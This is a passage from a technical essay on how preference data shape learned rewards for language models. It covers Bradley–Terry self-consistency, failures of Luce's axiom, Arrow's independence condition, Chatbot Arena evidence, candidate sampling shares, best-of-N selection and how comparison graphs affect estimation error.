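- Competitors 1 and 3 both play 2 and 4. Both draw with 2, but 1 draws with 4 and 3 loses to 4. So 1 ranks above 3.
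- Competitors 2 and 4 both play 1 and 3. Both draw with 1, but 4 beats 3 and 2 only draws with 3. So 4 ranks above 2.
- Suppose 2 ranked at least as high as 1. Then 4 would rank above 3, because 4 is above 2 and 1 is above 3. Competitor 1 drew with 2 and 4, and competitor 2 drew with 1 and 3. So 1 would have the same results as 2 against stronger opponents, and would have to rank above 2. This contradicts the supposition, so 1 ranks above 2.

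If we reverse the one decisive match, so that 3 beats 4, the ring becomes a mirror image of what it was, and the same argument puts 2 above 1. Only the match between 3 and 4 has changed, so a method that satisfied independence of irrelevant matches would have to leave 1 and 2 in the same order. Therefore, no method can satisfy both properties.

The Bradley–Terry fit is self-consistent because its likelihood equations require predicted wins to equal actual wins. Suppose i has results at least as good as j's, against opponents with scores at least as high. If i had a lower score than j, the fit would predict fewer wins for i than for j, but i has at least as many. In Csató's ring, with equal pair frequencies, the fitted scores are 0.89 for competitor 4, 0.30 for 1, −0.30 for 2 and −0.89 for 3. If 3 beats 4 instead, every score changes sign. Competitors 1 and 2 split their comparisons with each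 other evenly in both cases, yet the fit gives 1 a 64% chance of beating 2 in the first case and 2 the same chance of beating 1 in the second.

That prediction is wrong about the direct comparison, but the reasoning behind it is sensible. If 4 is much better than 3, a draw with 4 is a better result than a draw with 3, and a method that satisfied independence of irrelevant matches would have to ignore this. Csató quotes González-Díaz, Hendrickx and Lohmann (2014), who in *Paired comparisons analysis* call this condition "a property one would rather not have" when players have different opponents. They also found Bradley–Terry to be among the best of the methods they tested against a longer list of properties.

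Csató (2018), in *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments*, proves that self-consistency conflicts with order preservation, the requirement that a player who ranks above another in both halves of a season also ranks above them in the season as a whole. The conflict remains even if every player has the same number of matches. A team that gets the same order from two datasets with a Bradley–Terry model therefore can't assume it will get that order after pooling them.

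The conflict with independence of irrelevant matches disappears in a round robin, where every pair meets equally often. Apart from each other, i and j then have the same opponents, so neither faces an easier set. Equal frequencies make the fitted order the Borda order, and i's Borda score doesn't depend on results between k and l. Those results can still change the size of the gap between i and j, which matters because training uses the size as well as the order.

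Dropping the full round robin can still leave the order of two particular responses unaffected by comparisons among the others. Csató shows that two other self-consistent methods keep the order within a group of competitors fixed as long as all members of the group meet any given outsider equally often. The likelihood equations give the same result for a Bradley–Terry fit when the group is a pair. If i faces every other response as often as j does, the one with more wins gets the higher score, regardless of how the other responses compare with each other. A team that cares most about the order of two responses can therefore compare both with each of the others equally often.

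Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that votes between two models on a large public leaderboard can change a third model's rank. Any self-consistent ranking of models with different opponents must sometimes behave this way, whether or not it uses Bradley–Terry, so the remedy has to come from the choice of opponents or from checks on the votes.

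### Whether people obey Luce's axiom

Luce's axiom fails to describe how people choose whenever a menu contains near-copies, as in the "cat" and "feline" example. Xu and colleagues argue that this failure does little harm when annotators compare two responses, but a great deal of harm when they pick the best of several.

Suppose there are two kinds of response, 60% of people like only the first kind, 40% like only the second, and nobody cares which response of their preferred kind they get. If each query offers one response of each kind, the first kind wins 60% of the time, and its fitted reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If each query instead offers two responses of the first kind and one of the second, the first two are chosen 30% of the time each and the third 40%. The fitted reward is then higher for the second kind, by log(0.4/0.3), or 0.29, so it favours what the minority likes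 even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Xu and colleagues also work out when this happens in general. Suppose a developer draws the n responses in each query independently, and each is of the first kind with probability ζ. With unlimited data, the reward favours the second kind whenever the share of people who like the first is below

F = (ζ − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζⁿ − (1 − ζ)ⁿ).

F is the average share of first-kind responses among the queries that contain both kinds. If the two kinds had equal scores, Luce's axiom would imply that the first kind wins that often, so the fit gives it the lower reward if it wins less often. With n = 2, every mixed query contains one response of each kind, so F is one half for any ζ, and the kind that most people prefer gets the higher reward. With n = 4 and ζ = 0.8, F is 0.66, so the first kind gets the lower reward even if 60% of people prefer it. When n is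 greater than 2, the more often the sampler produces the kind that most people prefer, the larger that majority must be for that kind to get the higher reward.

An experiment with the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" supported this. GPT-3.5 tended to give concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotator, with instructions to prefer concise answers 30% of the time and informative ones 70% of the time. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on 800 pairs of answers and another on 800 queries with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. In both datasets, the annotator chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. On new pairs, the first reward model predicted about 70% of choices correctly, but the second did worse than chance because it usually scored GPT-3.5's answer higher. The three GPT-4 answers in each query split the 70%, so each was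 chosen about 23% of the time, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer. The experiment used one prompt and no human annotators, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on either.

The query format is therefore a bigger risk here than the Bradley–Terry formula. Halpern and colleagues note that developers who collect rankings of several responses often convert them into pairs. In the two-kind example, this conversion removes the problem because every pair with one response of each kind then splits 60 to 40.

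Pairs can still cause problems in some uses. Inclusive learning trains a language model to produce responses in proportion to people's preferences, using each response's log-probability as its reward. Even when a query offers one response of each kind, the method fits the odds between individual responses, so the less popular kind gains probability whenever it has more possible wordings. If the first kind has 10 wordings and the second has 100, the model produces the first kind only 15/115, or 13%, of the time under Xu and colleagues' formula, though 60% of people prefer it.

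The reassurance about pairs also depends on there being only two kinds of response. With two kinds, there is only one choice probability to match, and two scores can match it exactly. In the three-response example, pairwise data alone produced very different rewards.

### Evidence from Chatbot Arena

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena to measure how far people depart from the product rule. The votes covered 129 language models and were cast between April 2023 and August 2024. The study drew on an old idea in choice theory, that people compare two similar options on the few details that differ. If so, an option with a small overall advantage should win a larger share of votes against a near-copy than against an unlike option, where taste matters more.

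They tested this by adding a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the log-odds of model i beating model j are k(s_i − s_j), where s is a model's score. They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of relatives, which they had identified from public names and documentation before looking at any votes:

| Relation between the models | Multiplier | 95% interval |
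|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from the same lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate from 55% to 57%, or from 70% to 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, whereas their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

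Most of the checks supported the pattern. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so launch timing doesn't explain the effect. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed the same pattern, with multipliers between 1.15 and 1.24. The multiplier for versions is the least certain, since it falls from 1.37 to 1.21 when the analysis includes every tie. Related models also tie more often, so voters tend either to see no difference between them or to agree about which is better.

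This matters little for a leaderboard's order, since about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models and correcting for the related ones moved no model by more than three places. It matters more to a lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one, which is better measured by comparing the two directly.

Two-answer votes can test only the product rule, so Bakshi and colleagues tested Luce's axiom itself with three-answer menus, using four language models as judges. Each menu held a first answer, an answer from an outsider model, and a third answer. The third answer came from a sibling of the first answer's model in some menus, and in others it was an unrelated answer of similar strength. The sibling's answer took votes mainly from the first answer, as "feline" did from "cat". When it was in the menu, the odds of judges choosing the outsider's answer over the first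 were about 11% higher (a log-odds shift of 0.10, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.16).

But that result pools votes over many prompts. When Bakshi and colleagues compared choices within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03, with an interval that included zero, although two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. Siblings tend to do well on the same prompts, so pooled choices can violate the axiom even if the choices on each prompt obey it. The distinction matters for reward models because they score responses to one prompt at a time.

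The direct evidence for reward data is more limited. In a dataset of human preferences between summaries, pairs of summaries from the same model had a multiplier of 1.17, but the effect wasn't clear in the training portion alone. If the effect is real, no single set of scores can match both same-model and cross-model pairs, so a reward fitted to a mixture of them will depend on their proportions.

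### The dispute over Arrow's condition

Arrow's theorem explains why a better formula won't rescue his condition. With three or more options, no rule can satisfy all of these requirements:

- It accepts any combination of individual rankings and always returns a collective ranking.
- If everyone prefers x to y, it ranks x above y.
- No single person's strict preferences always decide the result.
- It meets Arrow's independence condition.

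A reward gives every response a number, so it always produces a ranking. When the team compares all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit also respects unanimity and has no dictator, so it must violate independence. Any other method that turns people's rankings into scores and meets the other requirements must violate it too.

Majority rule satisfies independence but doesn't guarantee a ranking. If a third of people rank three options x, y, z, another third y, z, x and the rest z, x, y, then two-thirds prefer x to y, two-thirds y to z and two-thirds z to x. A model that predicts each pair's choice probability directly can represent this cycle, but a reward can't. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains a language model on pairwise preferences without a reward. It avoids forcing a cycle into a ranking, but it still has to settle which responses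 to produce when there is a cycle.

Arrow defended independence mainly by its "direct appeal to intuition", according to Stanford University's course slides *Preference Aggregation*. Arrow argued that if a candidate dies after an election, we should cross that name off every ballot and decide from what is left. In 1967 Arrow called the condition stricter than desirable but still saw a practical benefit, because without it a decision could require endless information about unavailable options.

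Maskin thinks the best reason for the condition is that it prevents vote splitting. In an example modelled on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump first, 35% Kasich and 25% Rubio. Trump wins if only first places count, even though 60% prefer Kasich to Trump, because Rubio takes votes that would otherwise go to Kasich. Votes split the same way in Xu and colleagues' three-response queries when the majority likes two of the responses. This is a strong argument against fitting rewards to "pick the best" data, but a weaker one against pairwise comparisons, where no third response can take votes from x or y.

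Maskin objects that Arrow's condition also discards information about how strongly people feel. Someone who ranks z between x and y probably sees a larger difference between x and y than someone who ranks them next to each other. For example, if a person's values for x, y and z are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the expected gap between x and y is 1/2 when z lies between them and 1/4 when it doesn't. Maskin proves that the expected gap is larger when z lies between them for any joint distribution of values that stays the same when the options' labels are swapped.

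This leads to a modified condition, which requires the collective order of x and y to stay the same only if each person still ranks them in the same order with the same number of options between them. This condition still rules out vote splitting. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies it along with several further requirements that nearly all standard rules meet.

How strongly the modified condition singles out the Borda count depends on details such as the number of candidates. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed rules for three candidates that satisfy the condition and other sensible requirements but are far from Borda. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a version of Maskin's result for more than three candidates and a finite number of voters. Neither result affects the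 point that a third option can carry useful information.

Maskin's defence assumes that the options are interchangeable, which is its weak point for reward learning. The assumption is reasonable for someone who chooses a voting rule long before knowing who will stand, but a developer controls which responses annotators see. Suppose the sampler produces ten paraphrases in place of z, and an annotator ranks all of them between x and y. On that ballot, x's Borda lead over y rises from two points to eleven, though the annotator prefers x no more strongly than before. The defence also covers only fits that follow the Borda order, and many query designs don't produce such fits.

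Asking annotators how much better one response is than another would be a more direct way to learn how strong their preferences are. Maskin is sceptical of such reports because people have an incentive to exaggerate and because no experiment can check them, whereas a ranking can be checked by offering someone a choice. Paid annotators have less reason to exaggerate than voters, but they may still use a scale differently from one another. A team that instead infers strength of preference from the number of responses ranked between two others needs to choose its candidate responses so that this number reflects people's preferences rather than the sampler.

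## Choosing the candidate responses and how often each appears

The way a team generates responses for comparison partly determines the learned reward. If the team draws both responses in each comparison independently from one distribution μ, the fitted scores rank responses by how often each beats a random draw from μ, which is the Borda order. If one response makes up 30% of the draws, every other response is compared with it 30% of the time, even if nobody would want to read it.

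### How an opponent's share affects the order

For responses i and j, the difference between the Borda scores is

B_i − B_j = Σ_k μ_k (p_ik − p_jk),

where μ_k is the share of draws that produce response k, and p_kk counts as 1/2. Each opponent k shifts the difference towards whichever of i and j does better against it, in proportion to how common k is. If i does better than j against every opponent, no choice of shares can put j ahead. Under Bradley–Terry this always holds for the response with the higher score. When the model is misspecified, i may do better against some opponents and j against others, and then the order can depend on the shares.

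Shirali and colleagues show how little it can take, using the earlier example whose two types value X, Y and Z at 6, 1 and 4 and at 3, 9 and 4. Suppose Z, everyone's second choice, makes up a share z of the draws and X and Y split the rest equally. Against X or Y as the opponent, Y does better than X by 0.0021, because Y wins slightly more than half of their direct comparisons. Against Z, X does better by 0.0545 (0.5749 − 0.5204). The difference is therefore

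B_X − B_Y = −0.0021(1 − z) + 0.0545z.

At z = 0.02 this is −0.0010, so Y ranks first. At z = 0.04 it is +0.0002, so X ranks first. The order changes at z = 0.0021/0.0566, or about 0.037.

| Z's share of the draws | X's Borda lead over Y | r_X − r_Y | Odds of X over Y after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.0010 | −0.004 | 0.96 to 1 |
| 4% | +0.0002 | +0.001 | 1.01 to 1 |
| 33% | +0.0168 | +0.067 | 2.0 to 1 |
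| 90% | +0.0488 | +0.197 | 7.2 to 1 |

The last column assumes β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes X and Y equally often. The reversal between 2% and 4% would make no visible difference to a trained model. A larger share for Z would visibly push the model towards X, although Y has the higher average reward (5, against 4.5 for X).

In the same example, if annotators are noisier, so that every reward gap counts for half as much in their choices, Y ranks above X under equal shares. A team that keeps its sampler but hires hastier annotators can therefore get a different order too.

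### How often the shares matter in survey data

To see whether real opinions behave like this, Shirali and colleagues used surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Each respondent picked a single answer, so the survey contains no pairwise comparisons, and the researchers had to infer the rewards using a choice model. They divided the respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and others (7%), and assumed that people in each group pick an answer with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the answer's reward in that group. The reward is then the logarithm of the share of the group that picked the answer, plus a constant. These rewards imply how often the group would choose any answer over any other.

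When all the answers appear equally often as opponents, "not too likely" has the highest Borda score, though no group likes it best. "Not at all likely" has the highest average reward. A different set of shares, at a total variation distance of 0.2 from equal shares, gives a different answer the top Borda score. Total variation distance is the amount of probability that has to move between options to turn one distribution into another. Raising Z from 2% to 4% in the earlier example is a distance of 0.02.

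Shirali and colleagues chose this question because it shows the effect. Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, changing the shares could alter the Borda ranking in 306 (20%) and the top answer in 136. In half of those 306, a shift of less than 0.23 was enough to alter the ranking.

The count depends on the choice model, because someone who ticks one answer doesn't reveal how they would rank the others. It also includes some extreme cases, since the search allowed an option's share to fall to 0.00001, which nearly removes it. On most questions the Borda ranking agreed with the average reward, which Shirali and colleagues suggest is because the groups often gave similar answers. The shares are therefore most likely to matter for prompts on which people disagree in different ways.

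### When one response dominates the draws

A very common response can also make the learned reward fit badly on a pair that doesn't include it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) construct a case with three kinds of response, a, b and c. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and chooses x over y with probability σ(s(u_x − u_y)), where s measures how decisively people choose. A small minority likes only b. Everyone else likes c best, likes a slightly and gets no utility from b.

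With s = 5, the paper's formula makes the minority 6.3% of the population. The minority values b at 1 and the others at 0, while the majority values c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0. People then choose a over b 68.5% of the time, and a's average utility is about three times b's. People rarely choose either over c, but they choose b over c 6.9% of the time and a over c only 4.8%, because the minority almost always chooses b over c but chooses a over c only half the time.

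If the three responses are equally common, the fit predicts that a beats b 65.8% of the time, which is close to the truth. If c instead makes up 98% of the draws, and a and b 1% each, the fit predicts that a beats b only 43.1% of the time, so it ranks them in the wrong order. Its error is 25 percentage points on a against b, but only about a quarter of a point on each pair with c. With three responses compared in pairs, a pair's frequency times the size of its error is the same for every pair, and here each pair with c is 98 times as common as a against b. Only about one in 200 comparisons of two different responses is between a and b. The order flips once c is 18 times as common as each of the other two.

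This would do little harm if the trained model could write c, which has the highest reward. But if the reference model almost never writes c and the trained model has to stay close to it, the trained model can effectively choose only between a and b. Gölz and colleagues prove that choosing b can then reduce average utility by a factor that grows exponentially with s.

The dominant response can be many similar texts instead of one. Gölz and colleagues note that many copies of c, each drawn as often as a, have the same effect as one very frequent c. A language model seldom repeats a long answer word for word, but it may well write hundreds of rewordings of the same refusal. If most of the candidates are refusals, the comparisons give a lot of information about whether people prefer an answer to a refusal and very little about which of two answers they prefer.

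### Where the candidates come from

Developers usually set the shares indirectly, by choosing which models to sample from, how many responses to draw and which ones to throw away.

Many developers sample candidate responses from the model they are training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) calls such data on-policy if the responses come from the current model or a recent checkpoint of it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual argument for on-policy data. A model in training soon writes responses quite unlike those in an old set of pairs, so comparisons of the old responses provide little information about the new ones. Its remedy is online DPO. At every step, the developer draws K new responses from the current model, scores them with a reward model, and trains the current model to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one.

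The mismatch exists even before training starts. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) used 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, to compare the probabilities that models gave to their own responses and to the dataset's. The models' own responses were more probable in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. The dataset's responses are therefore untypical of what the models write, but a reward fitted to them may still be accurate on the models' own.

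New candidates need new judgements, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* points out that using a judge throughout training is expensive. A cheaper alternative is to generate one batch from the model before training and mix it with existing data. Sampling from the current model also changes μ during training. As the model produces some responses more often, they also appear more often as opponents, so the ranking of two responses can reverse between rounds even if the annotators' preferences stay the same.

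The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of a Japanese language model chose its comparisons. They drew four responses per prompt from the model they were about to train, had another language model score them, and paired a top-scoring response with one or two of the lowest-scoring. For prompts about helpfulness, they kept a prompt only if its best score was above 6 and at least 2 points above its worst. They also dropped any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to stop the model from learning that longer is better. Each of these steps changes how often different responses appear in the dataset. A response that usually comes second or third of four is seldom included, even if the model writes it often, and an unusually long response is included only when the response paired with it is also long.

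Other datasets draw on many models. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes the preference data for the open model Tülu 3, which has 270,000 pairs with responses from 24 models. For part of its data, *Olmo 3* (2025) always includes some responses from weaker models among those the judge sees, then uses the worst as the rejected response to make the difference within each pair as large as possible.

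Datasets like SmolLM 3's are at the other extreme, pairing responses from one strong model with responses from one weak one. *EngGPT2* (2026) followed that design. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared it with a mixed dataset by regenerating that dataset's responses with one strong and one weak model. Across seven benchmarks, the original mixture raised a small model's average score by 3.18 percentage points, while five such pairs raised it by between 0.15 and 1.32. These results favour variety, but benchmarks of maths, coding and instruction-following can't show whether a reward reflects what people prefer.

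### What best-of-N selection does to the reward

When a developer draws N responses and uses the best as the chosen one, this selection affects the learned reward. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* works out how, for an idealised judge who ranks responses by a true reward without error. Let F(y) be the probability that a random draw is no better than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it is strictly worse. The best of N draws is y if all N are no better than y and at least one of them is y. The probability of this is F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

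Suppose the rejected response is a separate draw from the same sampler. The chosen and rejected responses are then independent, so Bradley–Terry holds exactly and the reward is

r(y) = log[(F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N)/P(y)] + a constant,

where P(y) is the probability that the sampler produces y. If every individual response is rare, this is very nearly (N − 1) log F(y). If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate batch of N, the reward is nearly (N − 1) log[F(y)/(1 − F(y))]. Both formulas rank responses in the same order as the true reward, but they space them very differently. With N = 4, the gaps are:

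| Responses compared | Rejected response is a random draw | Rejected response is the worst of N |
|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile over 10th | 4.83 | 6.59 |
| 90th percentile over 50th | 1.76 | 6.59 |
| 99th percentile over 90th | 0.29 | 7.19 |

A reward learned from comparisons against random draws separates bad responses from average ones but hardly distinguishes good from excellent. If the comparisons are against the worst of N responses instead, the reward separates all four levels widely.

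In both cases, the fitted reward depends on the true reward only through a response's percentile among the sampler's outputs. If the developer switches to a stronger sampler, the same response falls to a lower percentile and the gaps between its fitted reward and those of other responses change, even though the judge and the true reward stay the same. This happens without any misspecification. Under Bradley–Terry, comparing a pair more often doesn't change the reward, but best-of-N selection also changes how often each response in a pair counts as the winner. The judge never compares the chosen response with the separate draw, and the size of the fitted gap depends on how often the separate draw is the better of the two.

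In practice, developers usually take the rejected response from the same batch of N. The chosen response is then better in every comparison, so the data put no limit on the reward gaps, and there is no formula for the result. For rewards with a fixed bound, the paper proves that the fit approaches the formulas above as N grows. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/(N − 1) if the rejected response is picked at random from the batch, and exponentially if it is the worst one. These bounds contain unknown constants, so they are of little use for a batch of four like LLM-jp-4's, and the paper leaves small N as an open problem.

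A larger N widens the gaps between responses in the reward that the data imply, which makes their order easier to learn from few pairs. It also concentrates the comparisons on extreme responses, so the middle is thinly covered. In a synthetic test, a large N gave the best accuracy on small datasets. From 8,192 pairs upwards, N = 2 did at least as well as any larger N, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. With real prompts from UltraFeedback and a reward model as the judge, N = 2 matched larger values as the dataset grew but didn't beat them. In that test, 8,192 pairs with N = 2 gave the same accuracy as 2,048 pairs with N = 16 and needed half as many generated responses.

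The paper therefore recommends a large N when labels are scarce and a small one when they are plentiful. Whether a large N saves labels depends on how annotators find the best response. The paper says this takes about log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which requires N − 1 comparisons. If annotators judge two responses at a time, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 would take 30,720 judgements, compared with 8,192 for the design with N = 2. A large N saves labels only if annotators can pick the best of many responses at a glance, as they might with images.

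The paper also recommends sampling more responses that fall in quality between the ones a developer wants to distinguish, because the gap between two responses grows with the share of draws between them. For example, a sampler that produces many mediocre answers helps separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. Results from tests with N = 4 mostly supported this. On a safety dataset, oversampling low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while oversampling high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. On grade-school maths problems, accuracy also fell when the sampler produced more top-scoring responses, probably because fewer then lay between the correct answers and the plausible wrong ones.

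These tests measured only how often the reward put two responses in the right order. Changing the sampler to widen a gap in reward also makes the trained model respond more strongly to that gap, but the paper doesn't test the trained model.

### Three ways to set the shares

A team can match the candidates to the responses the deployed model would write. This puts the most accurate comparisons where the reward will be used, and it gives the Borda score a practical meaning, the chance that people prefer a response to what the model would usually say. It also avoids the mismatch behind the exponential loss in Gölz and colleagues' construction, though they leave open how large the loss can be when the comparisons come from the reference model. But the mix of responses to match changes with every round of training, and rare responses get little weight even if they are dangerous. A model that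 writes harmful instructions once in 10,000 answers would hardly ever supply one for comparison.

A fixed reference distribution avoids the drift. The team publishes and sticks to a list of models, their sampling settings and the share of candidates that each supplies. Scores from different years or laboratories are then measured against the same opponents, and outsiders can check whether a change in the ranking came from people's preferences or from the candidates. But somebody has to choose the list, and if each model supplies the same share, a laboratory with five models on it has five times the weight of a laboratory with one. The list also becomes outdated. Once the model in training writes better answers than anything on the list, nearly all its responses beat nearly all the opponents, and the comparisons no longer show which of its responses are better.

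Equal weights for all candidates are the simplest to explain, and they stop a response from gaining influence just because a model writes it often. They suit a short, hand-picked list that includes rare but important cases. However, the team has to decide what counts as a separate candidate. If c appears in 98 wordings and a and b in one each, equal weights reproduce the lopsided design in which the fit ranked a and b in the wrong order. Grouping near-copies and weighting the groups equally would fix this, but the result then depends on how the team draws the groups. Equal weights can also use many of the comparisons on answers that no deployed model would give.

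When a reward will train one particular model, the best default is to sample candidate responses about as often as that model produces them, with a share reserved for rare responses that would do serious harm. A fixed reference distribution is better when scores have to stay comparable over time. In both cases, the shares that matter are those that remain after any filtering by length or score. Reweighting can adjust these shares after collection, but it can't add comparisons with responses that the sampler never produced.

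## Choosing which pairs to compare

Ten responses make 45 possible pairs, but comparing nine of those pairs can be enough to link all ten responses. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, a poor choice of pairs makes the fitted scores noisier, and more data reduces the noise. If the model is false, the choice of pairs changes the scores that the fit converges to, and collecting more data doesn't correct this. A set of pairs that keeps noise low can therefore still lead to poor scores when the model is false. Most of the theory assumes that each response has its own free score, whereas a neural reward model shares parameters between responses and can often work with fewer links among them.

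### Whether finite scores exist

A connected graph doesn't guarantee finite scores. The data must also meet the condition that Hamilton and colleagues cite, which is that for every split of the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, credit this condition to Zermelo and to L. R. Ford's 1957 proof. They also give an equivalent form, in which a chain of wins must lead from every response i to every other response j, so that i beat something, which beat something else, and so on down to j.

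When Ford's condition fails, the comparisons either fail to determine the gap between two groups or push it towards infinity. Software still returns a number, but it depends on the settings. Suppose A beats B in all 100 comparisons and the team adds a penalty of (λ/2)Σ r_i² to the total loss. The fitted gap is 3.9 with λ = 1 and 5.8 with λ = 0.1.

Some comparison graphs are much more likely than others to fail Ford's condition. Suppose a strong answer beats each of nine equally good weaker ones 95% of the time, and the team can make 180 comparisons. If it compares the strong answer 20 times with each of the others, the graph is a star. Removing any line from a star disconnects an answer, so Ford's condition requires both answers in each of the nine pairs to win at least once. The strong answer has a 36% chance of winning all 20 comparisons in a given pair, and a 98% chance of doing so in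 at least one pair. If the team instead compares all 45 pairs four times each, chains of wins almost certainly lead from each weaker answer to every other, so the strong answer only has to lose one of its 36 comparisons for the condition to hold. It wins all 36 about 16% of the time.

Bong and Rinaldo prove that the condition fails with probability at most 2/√n for n items, provided the graph is connected well enough, given the number of comparisons and the spread of scores. The bound is 2% for 10,000 items but 63% for ten, so a team with a short candidate list learns more by simulating its own design than from the bound.

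Many preference datasets have one comparison per prompt. If each response has its own free score, every such prompt fails Ford's condition, because the winner has never lost. Developers still get finite rewards from these datasets because of the network's shared parameters, penalties and early stopping.

### Measuring how well a graph is connected

The standard tool for precision is the graph Laplacian, a matrix with one row and one column per response. Call it G, since L already stands for the loss. Its diagonal entry for response i is the share of all comparisons that include i, and its entry for i and j is −w_ij. If each response i has a number v_i, then

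vᵀGv = Σ w_ij (v_i − v_j)²,

where the sum runs over pairs. The smallest eigenvalue of G is always zero, because giving every response the same number makes the sum zero. The second smallest, λ₂, is the algebraic connectivity. It is zero if the graph is disconnected and small if the graph has a bottleneck, which Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021), in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*, describe as dense regions with very few links between them.

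Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use λ₂ to bound the error when the model is true and the team fixes the pairs in advance. Let E be the expected total squared error of the n scores after M comparisons, for the least favourable true scores within a fixed range. Then

c n²/M ≤ E ≤ C n/(λ₂M),

where c and C depend on that range but not on the graph. The lower bound applies to any method of estimation, so a cleverer fit can't beat it by more than a constant factor.

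Each comparison involves two responses, so the eigenvalues of G add up to 2 and λ₂ is at most 2/(n − 1). The complete graph, which compares every pair equally often, reaches this maximum. Its error grows as n²/M, as does the star's. For a path, which compares each response only with its neighbours in a line, Shah and colleagues show that the error grows at least as fast as n³/M. Doubling the number of responses on a path therefore requires at least eight times as many comparisons to keep the same total error, compared with four times for a complete graph or a star.

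### Ten responses under one budget

Growth rates are of little use when there are only ten responses. A finer measure is T, the trace of the pseudo-inverse of G, which equals the sum of 1/λ over the nonzero eigenvalues of G. Shah and colleagues prove that the error is proportional to T/M if annotators report a noisy numerical gap between two responses, and they conjecture the same for Bradley–Terry choices. For a fixed set of responses with similar scores, standard large-sample theory supports the conjecture and gives a total squared error of about 4T/M. The 4 is the reciprocal of p(1 − p) = 1/4, the Fisher information from one comparison when either response is equally likely to be chosen.

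For the complete graph on ten responses, each pair has frequency 1/45 and all nine nonzero eigenvalues equal 2/9, so T = 9 × 4.5 = 40.5. The star has eight eigenvalues of 1/9 and one of 10/9, so T = 72 + 0.9 = 72.9. The path's eigenvalues are (2/9)(1 − cos(πk/10)) for k from 1 to 9, and their reciprocals add up to T = 148.5.

The same calculation works for other designs, if the team divides its budget equally among the pairs it compares:

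| Comparison graph | Different pairs | λ₂ | T | Squared error relative to complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 45 | 0.222 | 40.5 | 1.0 |
| Five responses, each against five others | 25 | 0.200 | 42.5 | 1.05 |
| Petersen graph | 15 | 0.133 | 49.5 | 1.2 |
| Star | 9 | 0.111 | 72.9 | 1.8 |
| Ring | 10 | 0.038 | 82.5 | 2.0 |
| Two complete groups of five with one link | 21 | 0.014 | 102.9 | 2.5 |
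| Path | 9 | 0.011 | 148.5 | 3.7 |

With 900 comparisons, the typical error in a score is about 0.13 for the complete graph, 0.18 for the star and 0.26 for the path. A team using the path would need 3,300 comparisons to match the complete graph's error.

The Petersen graph is a pentagon around a five-pointed star, with each corner of the pentagon joined to one point of the star. Each response is compared with three others, yet the squared error is only 22% higher than the complete graph's. The Petersen graph is a small example of an expander, a graph with few lines and no bottleneck. Shah and colleagues recommend expanders when a team has too few comparisons to cover every pair.

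Adding one more pair to close a path into a ring nearly halves the error. For the two groups of five, the easiest fix is to use more of the comparisons on the link between them. Raising the link's share from 5% to 19% cuts T from 102.9 to 72.4. A dataset could easily have this shape, with two weakly linked groups, if annotators mostly compared answers from the same model.

Held-out accuracy hides these differences. With 900 comparisons, the standard error of the gap between two directly compared responses is 0.2 in the complete graph, the star and the path. Errors build up along the path, so the gap between its two ends has a standard error of 0.6, compared with 0.2 for any pair in the complete graph. Shah and colleagues prove more generally that when each pair is weighted by how often it is compared, the average squared error of the gaps shrinks at the same rate on every connected graph.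 A reward learned from the path would therefore look as good on a test set drawn from its nine pairs as a reward learned from the complete graph would on one drawn from all 45.

The ranking of graphs assumes that the responses are fairly close in quality. A comparison that one side wins 95% of the time carries only 19% as much information as an even one. If each of the ten responses is two points better than the next, and so beats it 88% of the time, most pairs in the complete graph have a nearly certain winner. The complete graph's total squared error is then at least 2.5 times that of a path linking the responses in order of quality. The team has to know the order already to build that path, which is one reason to choose pairs as the comparison results come in.

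### Separate bounds for each pair

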